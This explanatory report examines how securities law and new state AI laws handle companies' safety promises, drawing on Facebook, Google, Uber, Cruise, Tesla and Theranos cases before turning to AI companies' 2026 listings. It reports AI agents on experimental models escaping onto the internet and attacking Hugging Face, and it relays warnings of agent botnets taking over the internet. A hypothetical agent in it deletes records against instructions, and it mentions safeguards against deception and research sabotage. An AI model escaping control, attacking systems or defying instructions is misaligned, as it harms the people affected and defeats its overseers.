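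Companies often put "we believe" in front of a claim, and the Supreme Court ruled on such statements in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had written in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The court held that an honest opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts showing that the opinion had a weaker basis than a reasonable investor would expect. A company that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" implies that it has checked. If it never tested them, or its own safety team had told it they were inadequate, investors could have a case.

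A company takes much less legal risk by saying nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), investors complained that Macquarie Infrastructure had not warned them about a coming international limit on sulfur in ship fuel, although one of its subsidiaries stored a lot of high-sulfur fuel. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that bans misleading statements, even if another rule required disclosure. A half-truth, meaning a statement that misleads because it leaves out important facts, does violate it. So an AI company that never discusses its safety tests faces little risk under Rule 10b-5 when a model fails one. If it boasts about the tests that the model passed, it may have to mention the failure too. Section 11 is stricter because it also covers required information that a company left out of its registration statement.

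A warning that something could happen can be a half-truth if it has already happened. In March 2018, Google discovered that a software flaw had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors, which described security failures as something that could happen, had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, allowed investors to sue over those reports. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The same court went further in a case against Facebook in 2023.

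In 1995, Congress gave companies extra protection for forecasts and plans. In a private lawsuit, a listed company is generally not liable for a forward-looking statement if it included meaningful warnings, or if investors cannot prove that the company knew the statement was false. This "safe harbor" does not cover IPOs or companies that do not yet file reports with the SEC. Judges have developed a similar but less certain protection for forecasts that come with clear warnings. A promise about future safety is therefore legally riskier in an IPO prospectus than in an annual report a year later, which gives companies a reason to hold back their firmest promises until after they list.

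### What regulators have punished so far

The SEC and the Justice Department have brought a series of cases over "AI washing", which Velikodny (2026, *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*) describes as misrepresenting or falsely advertising what a company's AI can do. The SEC brought its first two in March 2024, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, when its then chairman, Gary Gensler, was warning companies about such claims. The two firms were fined a combined $400,000 (PLANADVISER, *2 Advisers Fined for ‘AI Washing’ Marketing Violations*). Later that year the agency settled with a third adviser, Rimar Capital, and charged its chief executive and a board member personally, a step that Seward & Kissel (2024) highlighted for the investment industry.

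| Company and date | What it claimed | What was true, according to the authorities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' own data to choose investments | It had not built this | $225,000 fine |
| Global Predictions, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 fine |
| Rimar Capital, October 2024 | AI carried out automated trading | The claims about AI trading were false | $310,000 in fines for two executives |
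| Presto Automation, January 2025 | Its voice AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | Order to stop, no fine |
| Nate, April 2025 | Its AI completed online purchases automatically | Workers abroad made them by hand | Criminal and civil fraud charges against the founder |

These companies were all small, and their claims were easy to check. Investigators could look at who was typing in Nate's orders. It is much harder to determine whether a frontier model is "safe", and experts inside the same company may disagree. But the law does not limit the SEC to claims about capability. Donahue reviewed the agency's statements from 2025 and found that it consistently said AI does not need a new set of investor protection principles.

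Investors have recovered money over safety claims in other industries. An explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in 2010. Massey had told investors that it put safety first, and had cited injury rates as evidence, which shareholders alleged were understated. A judge let their lawsuit go ahead, and it settled for $265 million. The injury rates helped the shareholders because a court can check whether specific figures are accurate.

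The most important case about an AI developer's safety claims began in November 2026, when the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight". According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs for weeks that agents were getting out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

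The state sued under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers activities that endanger the community. The front page of the complaint did not name SB 53, although that law had been in force for ten months. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the hack fell outside SB 53 and that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, considered this a mistake. SB 53's duty to report incidents mostly depends on deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and its ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk. To use that ban, the state would have to argue that OpenAI's assurances about its experiments were statements about managing catastrophic risk. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it has to show only that the assurances were likely to deceive the public.

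### Four sentences put to the test

Suppose an AI company publishes four sentences in June, just before its IPO: "Safety is our priority." "We test every model before release." "We will pause if tests fail." "Our models could act against instructions." The company had recently halved its safety team and had released one model in the spring without testing it. In May, one of its agents had deleted a customer's records after being told not to. In September, after the listing, a new model fails a safety test and the company releases it anyway.

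| Sentence | In the prospectus (Section 11) | In an interview (Rule 10b-5) | In the safety framework (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety is our priority" | Almost certainly safe | Almost certainly safe | Almost certainly safe |
| "We test every model before release" | Liable if the untested model was important, even if the mistake was honest | Liable if the speaker knew or was reckless | Penalty likely if the tests concern catastrophic risk |
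| "We will pause if tests fail" | Liable only if the company did not mean it, or hid facts that undercut it | The same, with proof of intent or recklessness | Penalty for releasing the model |
| "Our models could act against instructions" | Liable if the May incident was important and investors did not know of it | The same, with proof of intent or recklessness | Penalty only if the sentence misleads about catastrophic risk |

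A company can say "Safety is our priority" without being punished, even if it has just halved its safety team, because a judge cannot say how large a team has to be before safety counts as a priority. The company might be punished if an executive said it in reply to a direct question about staff cuts, because the context would give the words a more definite meaning.

The word "every" makes the second sentence risky, because a single untested model proves it false. The company would argue that the untested model was a minor update that no investor cared about. It could have avoided this problem by writing that it "generally" tests its models.

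The promise "We will pause if tests fail" would do the most to protect the public, but investor protection law handles it badly. The company broke it in September, but a court would ask what its leaders intended in June. Investors would need evidence such as a June email saying the company would release the model whatever the tests showed. The spring release helps their case a little, since a company that skips tests may not take the results seriously. Under SB 53, intent would not matter if the promise was in the company's framework and the test concerned catastrophic risk. The duty to follow the framework would not cover a promise made only in a blog post.

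The fourth sentence is literally true, but it leaves readers thinking that nothing of the kind has happened. The *Alphabet* ruling makes such a statement risky for a company in California. The company could easily fix it by writing "our models have acted against instructions, and may do so again." It could also defend itself by showing that the incident was already in the news, because investors cannot easily claim they were misled about something the market knew.

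### Why the vaguest promise is the safest

A lawyer reviewing these four sentences would leave the first alone and try to soften the others. "Every model" would become "our most capable models", and "will pause" would become "will consider appropriate measures". Each edit lowers the risk of a lawsuit but makes the promise harder to check.

The usual objection to making companies liable for vague promises as well is that they would stop making any. After any accident, a plaintiff could say that safety had plainly not been the priority, and a jury would judge with hindsight. A cautious company would delete the promise, and after *Macquarie* it could usually say nothing without being liable. The public would then lose even the weak pressure that a vague promise creates, since employees and journalists can quote it back to the company. This objection is convincing for slogans but much weaker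 for specific claims about existing practice, which a company can check before it publishes them.

The state AI laws partly avoid the problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework, so they cannot stay silent. But a company can still choose loose wording, as a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model showed in February 2026. OpenAI rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said the company's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research. OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed this one could not. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" but insisted it had obeyed the law. The attorney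 general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

In September the Midas Project made a second complaint, described by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, but had not done so for its latest releases. This complaint is a better test of the law because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

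New York may be able to penalize a company for vague wording alone. Its law requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each risk, and allows a penalty for publishing a document that does not comply. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). From January 2027, that office could specify how much detail is enough. A framework full of phrases like "appropriate measures" could then be a violation even if no accident has happened.

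## What happened to the safety promises of earlier technology companies?

The AI companies that listed in 2026 have been public for only a few months. Older technology companies also promised to protect people from their products, and regulators, courts and journalists have had years to check whether they did. Facebook has the longest record, and it made promises to users, investors and Congress.

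### Facebook and its users' data

Facebook told its users that they controlled who saw their information. In November 2011 the FTC accused it of breaking that promise. Users who chose the "Friends Only" setting were still sharing data with the apps their friends used. Facebook had also promised not to give personal information to advertisers but, according to the agency, did so anyway. The campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and a coalition of consumer groups had complained to the FTC about the company. In July 2010 EPIC had also urged Congress to strengthen privacy law, according to its timeline, *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order*.

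Facebook settled with the FTC without a fine. It agreed to stop misleading people about privacy and to let outside auditors check its privacy program every two years for 20 years. The company signed the agreement in November 2011, and the order became final on August 10, 2012, according to the FTC's case file, *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc., a corporation*. Facebook held its IPO in between, in May 2012, and raised $16 billion.

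That same May, Facebook added a notice to its main privacy page saying that apps used by a person's friends could also receive that person's data. According to the FTC (2019), Facebook removed the notice four months after the order became final, although it was still sharing the data. The agency did not connect either change to the IPO. In April 2014, Facebook announced that it would stop letting outside developers collect data about app users' friends. It privately gave existing apps another year, and the FTC alleged that some sharing continued until at least June 2018.

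In 2014 about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz app by Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic. The app also collected data about their friends, and Kogan's company passed data on tens of millions of people to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. *The Guardian* reported in December 2015 that the firm had used the data to support Ted Cruz's presidential campaign, and Facebook privately asked for the data to be deleted. For more than two years afterwards, Facebook told investors only that user data "may be improperly accessed, used or disclosed", according to the SEC's *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors* (2019). In March 2017 a spokesperson told a reporter that Facebook's investigation had found nothing to suggest wrongdoing.

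In March 2018 *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica had kept the data. Christopher Wylie, who used to work at the firm, helped with the reporting. Facebook's shares fell nearly 7 percent on the next trading day. Strong quarterly results in April then lifted them by more than 9 percent.

In July 2019 Facebook settled with the SEC and the FTC on the same day. It paid the SEC $100 million, without admitting or denying the charges, and the FTC $5 billion, then by far the largest privacy penalty in the world. The FTC penalty equaled about a month of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the deal. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it protected executives whom the agency had not properly investigated.

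Facebook paid nothing when the FTC first accused it of misleading users, but the order that followed turned a loose promise into a legal duty. Facebook later paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken that order. The state AI laws do something similar for published safety frameworks, but with much smaller penalties.

Facebook's shareholders have had more difficulty than the regulators. They sued in 2018, and a federal judge in California dismissed their case three times. The Ninth Circuit revived part of it in 2023, holding that they had adequately alleged that the company's risk factors were false (Justia's *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023)). Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard arguments in November 2024 and dismissed the appeal later that month without deciding the legal question.

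In February 2026 the same judge, Edward Davila, ruled on what remained of the case against Facebook in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Facebook argued that it would make "no sense" to deceive the public through risk factors "buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers". Davila disagreed because the whole purpose of those filings is to inform the market. An AI company should not expect the length of its risk factors to protect it either.

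Davila also let the investors pursue claims based on Facebook chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's April 2018 testimony to Congress. He had said users had "complete control" over what they shared, while Facebook was allegedly still giving favored companies access to data against users' settings.

But Davila refused to reopen the claim about the spokesperson's answer to the reporter. The judge had dismissed it in 2021 because the investors had not shown that Facebook knew Cambridge Analytica was still using the data, and the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal. The SEC had cited the same answer in its case against Facebook, but its charges did not require proof of an intent to deceive. The shareholders sued eight years ago and have not yet had a trial.

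### Facebook and teenagers

In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that research showed social apps could benefit people's mental health. But Facebook's own researchers had reported on a 2019 internal slide that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company later objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that most teenagers in the survey reported no harm on other questions. This was a fair objection to the statistic, but Facebook had not published the research, so nobody outside the company could have assessed it.

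Outsiders learned of the slide because Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021. She gave them to the SEC, Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories about them that September. Facebook changed its corporate name to Meta the following month.

New Mexico's investigators then gathered their own evidence by setting up accounts posing as children of 14 and younger. They said that Meta's platforms steered sexually explicit material to these accounts, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Hit With $375 Million Verdict in New Mexico Child Safety Case*. In March 2026 a jury agreed with the state that Meta had made false or misleading statements and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience (PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*). According to a briefing by the New Mexico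 Department of Justice, the jurors counted 75,000 violations at the maximum of $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. The Durango Herald reported that this was less than a fifth of what prosecutors wanted, and that Meta's shares rose 5 percent in after-hours trading.

A day after that verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent toward a young woman who said she had become addicted to their products as a child. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Her lawyers focused on design features such as endless feeds, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post. Meta has appealed, and its spokesperson said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

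The largest case ended in August, eight days after trial began, when Meta settled with 51 states and territories that had accused it of designing addictive products and lying about their safety. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus $5 billion if other large social media companies adopt similar protections, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The Alaska Attorney General (2026) called the agreement one of the largest state consumer protection settlements outside the tobacco deals of the 1990s. A federal judge approved the settlement the same day, after pressing the lawyers on the details (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

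Some of the settlement's terms matter more than the money. Teenagers will get a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift. An independent auditor will have broad access to information and can take concerns straight to the attorneys general. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the settlement also bars Meta from making more false statements about its safety features, and another such statement would violate a court order.

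| Case | What it was about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2011 | Broken privacy promises | No fine, 20 years of audits |
| FTC, July 2019 | Allegedly breaking the earlier order | $5 billion |
| SEC, July 2019 | Misleading investors about data misuse | $100 million |
| Users' class action, December 2022 | Sharing data without consent | $725 million |
| New Mexico jury, March 2026 | Misleading statements and unfair treatment of children | $375 million; Meta plans to appeal |
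| Los Angeles jury, March 2026 | Negligence toward one user | $6 million, jointly with YouTube; Meta has appealed |
| New Mexico judge, August 2026 | Harm to young people as a public nuisance | $567 million |
| States and territories, August 2026 | Addictive design and false safety claims | $12.1 to $17.1 billion |

The $567 million the court ordered Meta to pay comes on top of the jury's penalty and is meant to address the harm to young people (Scripps News, *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health*, 2026). Meta has also settled cases before a jury could decide them. In May it settled the first school district case to approach trial (Ortutay, *A school district’s lawsuit against Meta for mental health costs*, 2026). In October it settled with a teenager during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff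 On Eve Of LA Trial*).

Meta can afford these large sums. The guaranteed part of the states' settlement averages $1.2 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the company's 2024 revenue. The new restrictions on teenagers' use could cost it more, since it earns money from the time people spend on its apps.

### Google's letter and its weapons pledge

Google's 2004 prospectus included a letter from its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who told investors that Google was "not a conventional company" and did not intend to become one. Under the motto "Don't be evil", they promised that the company would do good things for the world even if it gave up some short-term profit, but nobody could sue over that promise. Page and Brin also warned that they would keep control through shares with extra votes, so ordinary shareholders would have little say if Google's values changed.

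Page and Brin's letter had one passage specific enough to check, which said that Google's search results were unbiased and that it took no payment for including anything in them. In 2012 Google started charging merchants to appear in its product search, which had been free. Danny Sullivan, a journalist who covered search engines, pointed out that this conflicted with the letter. Google could reasonably answer that it labeled the paid listings as sponsored, and no regulator punished it for breaking the promise. The European Commission fined it €2.42 billion in 2017 for favoring its own shopping service in search results, but it did so under competition law, and the letter made no difference to the case.

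Google made its clearest safety promise in June 2018. News had come out in March that it was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage with AI under Project Maven, and thousands of employees signed a letter of protest. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI Principles that listed things it would not build, including weapons and any surveillance technology that violated international norms. It said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

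Google deleted the list on February 4, 2025, and journalists noticed the same day. In the new version, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but did not rule out any type of product. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that global competition for AI leadership had intensified and that democracies should lead.

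Google faced no penalty for withdrawing the pledge. Its parent company's shares fell the next day, but the company had just announced disappointing cloud sales and a plan to spend $75 billion that year, mostly on AI infrastructure. The pledge was voluntary and Google withdrew it openly, so it deceived nobody about its current position. The law therefore offered little recourse, even though the pledge was probably the most concrete limit any large AI developer had set on its own products. The pledge still had some value, because employees could hold Google to it for more than six years.

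### Uber, Cruise and Tesla

Companies that test driverless cars on public streets expose people to danger. Uber said a trained operator sat behind the wheel of each test car to reduce that danger. On March 18, 2018, one of its cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone.

Uber had reasons to expect trouble. It had recently gone from two people in each test car to one. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving unit, emailed executives that the cars were hitting things far too often and that some operators were poorly trained. The Information published the warning in December 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates crashes, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software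 never recognized her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving tests.

Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests in the state. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. At the end of 2020, Uber handed its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora.

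Uber went public in May 2019, between the crash and the agency's final report. It disclosed the death and the halt to testing in its prospectus, but both had already been front-page news. The agency did not blame an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber until November, six months after the IPO. A prospectus can therefore describe an accident truthfully before anyone outside the company knows the cause.

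Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, ran full-page newspaper advertisements in July 2023 with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". That October, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise told journalists about the first part of the accident but left out the dragging. It played video of the crash for officials without pointing out the dragging, and poor internet connections sometimes interrupted the video. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators rather than a plan to deceive.

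California's Department of Motor Vehicles heard about the dragging from another agency 11 days after the crash. On October 24, three weeks after the crash, it suspended Cruise's permits and told the public why. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November. The company later paid $112,500 to a state regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $500,000 to the Justice Department, and admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, but losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

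In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a car driving itself, with a caption claiming that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". Former employees told *The New York Times* in 2021 that Tesla had mapped the route beforehand and that the car had hit a barrier during filming. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's self-driving software, testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that the video did not show what a customer's car could do, Reuters reported in January 2023.

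Investors sued a few weeks later, alleging that Tesla and Musk had exaggerated for years how safe and capable the company's driving software was. A federal judge dismissed the suit in September 2024. The judge found that some of the statements were forecasts, which the law can protect even when they repeatedly prove wrong, and that the investors had not shown the others to be false when Tesla made them.

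Cases not brought by investors were more successful. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash that killed a 22-year-old woman while the driver was relying on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The victims' lawyers hired an expert who recovered crash data that Tesla said it did not have. In December 2025 a California administrative judge found that the name "Autopilot" misled customers. Tesla dropped the name from its marketing in California and avoided a suspension of its sales license.

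### Theranos, which never listed

Theranos, a blood-testing company, claimed that it could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger prick. It raised more than $700 million from private investors, who valued it at $9 billion. According to the SEC, Theranos's own machine could handle only about 12 of the more than 200 tests the company offered to patients, and the company ran the others on equipment from other manufacturers. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, also told investors to expect revenue of $100 million in 2014, but revenue that year was a little over $100,000.

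Two young Theranos employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, saw the bad results and complained to regulators. They also helped John Carreyrou of *The Wall Street Journal*, who exposed the company in October 2015, about two years after it began testing patients. Theranos threatened its critics with lawsuits, and Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. Without sources willing to take such risks, a journalist might not have had a story.

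Holmes settled with the SEC in 2018 but was also criminally prosecuted. A jury convicted her in January 2022 of defrauding investors, and the judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison. Her case shows that fraud law applies in full to companies that never sell shares to the public, including OpenAI and Anthropic during the years it raised money privately.

The same jury acquitted Holmes of defrauding patients, who had relied on the test results to make decisions about their health. Another jury convicted her business partner, Ramesh Balwani, of defrauding both investors and patients. In 2017, Arizona's attorney general secured $4.65 million in refunds for patients in the state. The court ordered Holmes and Balwani to repay $452 million to investors.

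### Promises that companies kept

Such cases cannot show how often technology companies break their promises. People remember these cases because something went wrong, and nobody keeps a list of the promises that companies honored.

Apple kept a difficult safety promise. In 2014 it told customers that it had designed its new iPhone software so that even Apple could not bypass the passcode. In February 2016 a judge ordered it to write special software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused in an open letter, arguing that such a tool would endanger every iPhone owner. Donald Trump, then running for president, called for a boycott, and Apple risked being held in contempt of court. The government dropped the case in March after paying someone else to get into the phone.

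Apple had been a listed company for 35 years by then, so a company with public shareholders can keep a costly promise. But privacy helped sell the iPhone, so breaking the promise might have cost Apple more than keeping it. Apple has sometimes given way when governments could threaten its access to a market. In 2018 it moved Chinese customers' cloud data to a company owned by a provincial government. In February 2025, under pressure from the British government, it withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from users in Britain rather than build a way around it.

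Uber also kept a promise that it could have dropped after its IPO. In May 2018 it said it would publish figures on sexual assaults during its rides. It repeated the plan in its 2019 prospectus and warned that the publicity could hurt its business. The report came out in December 2019, seven months after the IPO. In it, Uber counted 5,981 sexual assaults reported in the United States over two years, and 107 deaths in crashes. Uber had promised a specific document by the end of a specific year, so outsiders could easily tell if it failed to publish.

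Uber's safety reports counted only the most serious types of sexual assault. In August 2025, *The New York Times* used sealed court records to show that riders and drivers had made about 400,000 reports of sexual assault or misconduct between 2017 and 2022. Uber's safety reports for those years included 12,522. Uber replied that about three-quarters of the larger number concerned less serious behavior, such as unwanted comments, and that it had not verified all the reports. Both figures may be accurate, but Uber chose which categories to count, and readers of its safety reports could not see what it had left out.

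### How the gaps came to light

The time between a company learning of a problem and the public hearing about it ranged from three weeks to about eight years:

| What the company knew | When it knew | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: its car had dragged a pedestrian | October 2023 | October 2023, three weeks later | State regulator |
| Uber: a manager's warning about test cars | March 2018 | December 2018 | Journalists with a leaked email |
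| Facebook: research on teenage girls | 2019 | September 2021 | Employee, then journalists |
| Theranos: its machine could not do most tests | By late 2013 | October 2015 | Employees and a journalist |
| Facebook: the scale of the Cambridge Analytica misuse | From December 2015 | March 2018 | Former contractor and journalists |
| Tesla: its self-driving video was staged | October 2016 | December 2021 | Former employees, later sworn testimony |
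| Uber: the full number of assault reports | From 2017 | August 2025 | Court records and journalists |

Google's deleted pledge does not belong in the table because the company changed a public web page, and anyone could see the difference.

Most of these stories came from insiders or former insiders, and journalists usually made them public. Courts were slow, but they could force a company to hand over records or make an engineer testify. None of the seven cases first became public through a prospectus or annual report, even though the law requires companies to disclose important facts in those documents.

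California's regulator was the quickest because it had three advantages the others lacked: the crash happened on a public street, other agencies had the footage, and Cruise needed a permit to operate. Facebook's research on teenagers left no such evidence outside the company. Without Haugen, the research might have stayed hidden until the states sued, if they had sued at all.

Punishment took even longer. Facebook paid its FTC penalty 16 months after the Cambridge Analytica story broke. Holmes was convicted more than six years after Carreyrou's first article, and Meta settled with the states nearly five years after Haugen's documents appeared. An executive who misleads the public may sell shares or leave the company before any punishment comes. Zuckerberg, for example, sold more than $5.2 billion of Facebook stock during the 18 months covered by the shareholders' suit.

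### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

As with Facebook, the best evidence about the safety of AI companies' products is held by the companies themselves. Outsiders can learn that an unreleased model failed a test only if the company publishes the result or an employee discloses it. Founders also have voting control of Anthropic and SpaceX, as they do of Meta and Google's parent company, so other shareholders can complain but rarely force a change. Google's reason for dropping its weapons pledge was that competitors were racing ahead, and any AI company could give the same reason.

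Outsiders can check some of AI companies' claims more easily than they could check Theranos's. Anyone can try to make a released AI model misbehave, much as New Mexico's investigators tested Instagram with fake children's accounts. But outsiders cannot test the experimental models that companies use internally, such as those behind the Hugging Face attack in July. California sued OpenAI over that attack within four months, much faster than the states acted against Meta. However, no US agency issues permits for training AI models, so nobody can stop an AI company's work as quickly as California stopped Cruise's cars.

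AI companies also differ from these earlier companies in what they say about danger. Facebook played down the harm it might be doing, and Cruise overstated how well its cars drove. AI companies publicly warn that their products could cause a catastrophe. An investor would struggle to argue that Anthropic hid the general danger, so a lawsuit would more likely challenge a claim about safeguards, such as how often the company tests its models or how closely it monitors them. California's suit against OpenAI relies on such a claim.

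The new state laws may help, but their penalties look small beside the $375 million penalty against Meta in New Mexico. The maximum there was only $5,000 per violation, but the jury found 75,000 violations. Under SB 53, California would need 375 violations at the full $1 million each to reach the same sum. The number of violations would depend on how judges count them. They might treat a false sentence in a safety framework as one violation, or as one for every day it stayed online.

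AI companies differ from these earlier companies most in the kind of harm they could cause. Facebook, Theranos and Uber faced penalties after their users, patients and passengers had been harmed. After an assault or a wrong blood test, a company can at least pay compensation and change its product. But if an AI system caused the kind of disaster that its developers warn about, a settlement five years later would be of little use. Smaller incidents may let regulators act earlier, as the Tempe crash did for driverless cars, but only if the companies report them or someone else finds out.

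## What did Anthropic tell the public and investors before its 2026 listing?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay for the general public about the dangers of AI on September 12, 2026. About six weeks later, on October 26, the company made public its prospectus, which described the dangers of AI to investors. Because the two texts appeared so close together, changes in the technology can explain few of the differences between them. Comparing them is therefore a good test of whether a company that warns the public about AI gives investors the same warning.

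### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* quoted the charge that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives".

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. According to The State of AI, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of this happening within the decade above 10 percent. Hubinger added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The estimate was personal, and Hubinger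 considered current models low-risk.

Investors could fairly ask whether the company would repeat any of this in a document its officers and directors had to sign. The State of AI argued that talking about extinction had done Anthropic very little harm until then and had helped it stand out from competitors. Semafor drafted a mock risk factor saying the company could not guarantee that its products would not "precipitate the collapse of civilization".

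*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than Amodei's earlier warnings because it called for the whole industry to slow down. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Amodei wrote that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. He thought companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

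Amodei's other reason was the attack on Hugging Face in July by AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models. The damage was small, but he thought more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He saw the problem as extending beyond OpenAI, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

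He then proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
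3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Vonk (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, a blog post published the same day, that the other two were requests to everyone else. Amodei wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, rather than halting training. Progress would "still seem fast", he wrote.

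Amodei also explained why he had not supported calls for a pause in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. He believed an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

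Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, endorsed the idea within two days. But a few days after the essay, Reuters reported that Anthropic was weighing a faster model release. A faster release would not have broken Amodei's one commitment, which was about evaluators and set no release schedule. But it would have been hard to reconcile with his definition of pacing, unless the evaluators had already had enough time to examine the model. Protests and a petition followed in November, the month Anthropic sold its shares.

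### What Anthropic told investors

The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus run to 69,800 words, about a third of the document. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) called them "unusually exhaustive". Many of these pages cover ordinary business problems, such as the risk that customers could cut their spending quickly while Anthropic is still bound by long contracts for computing power.

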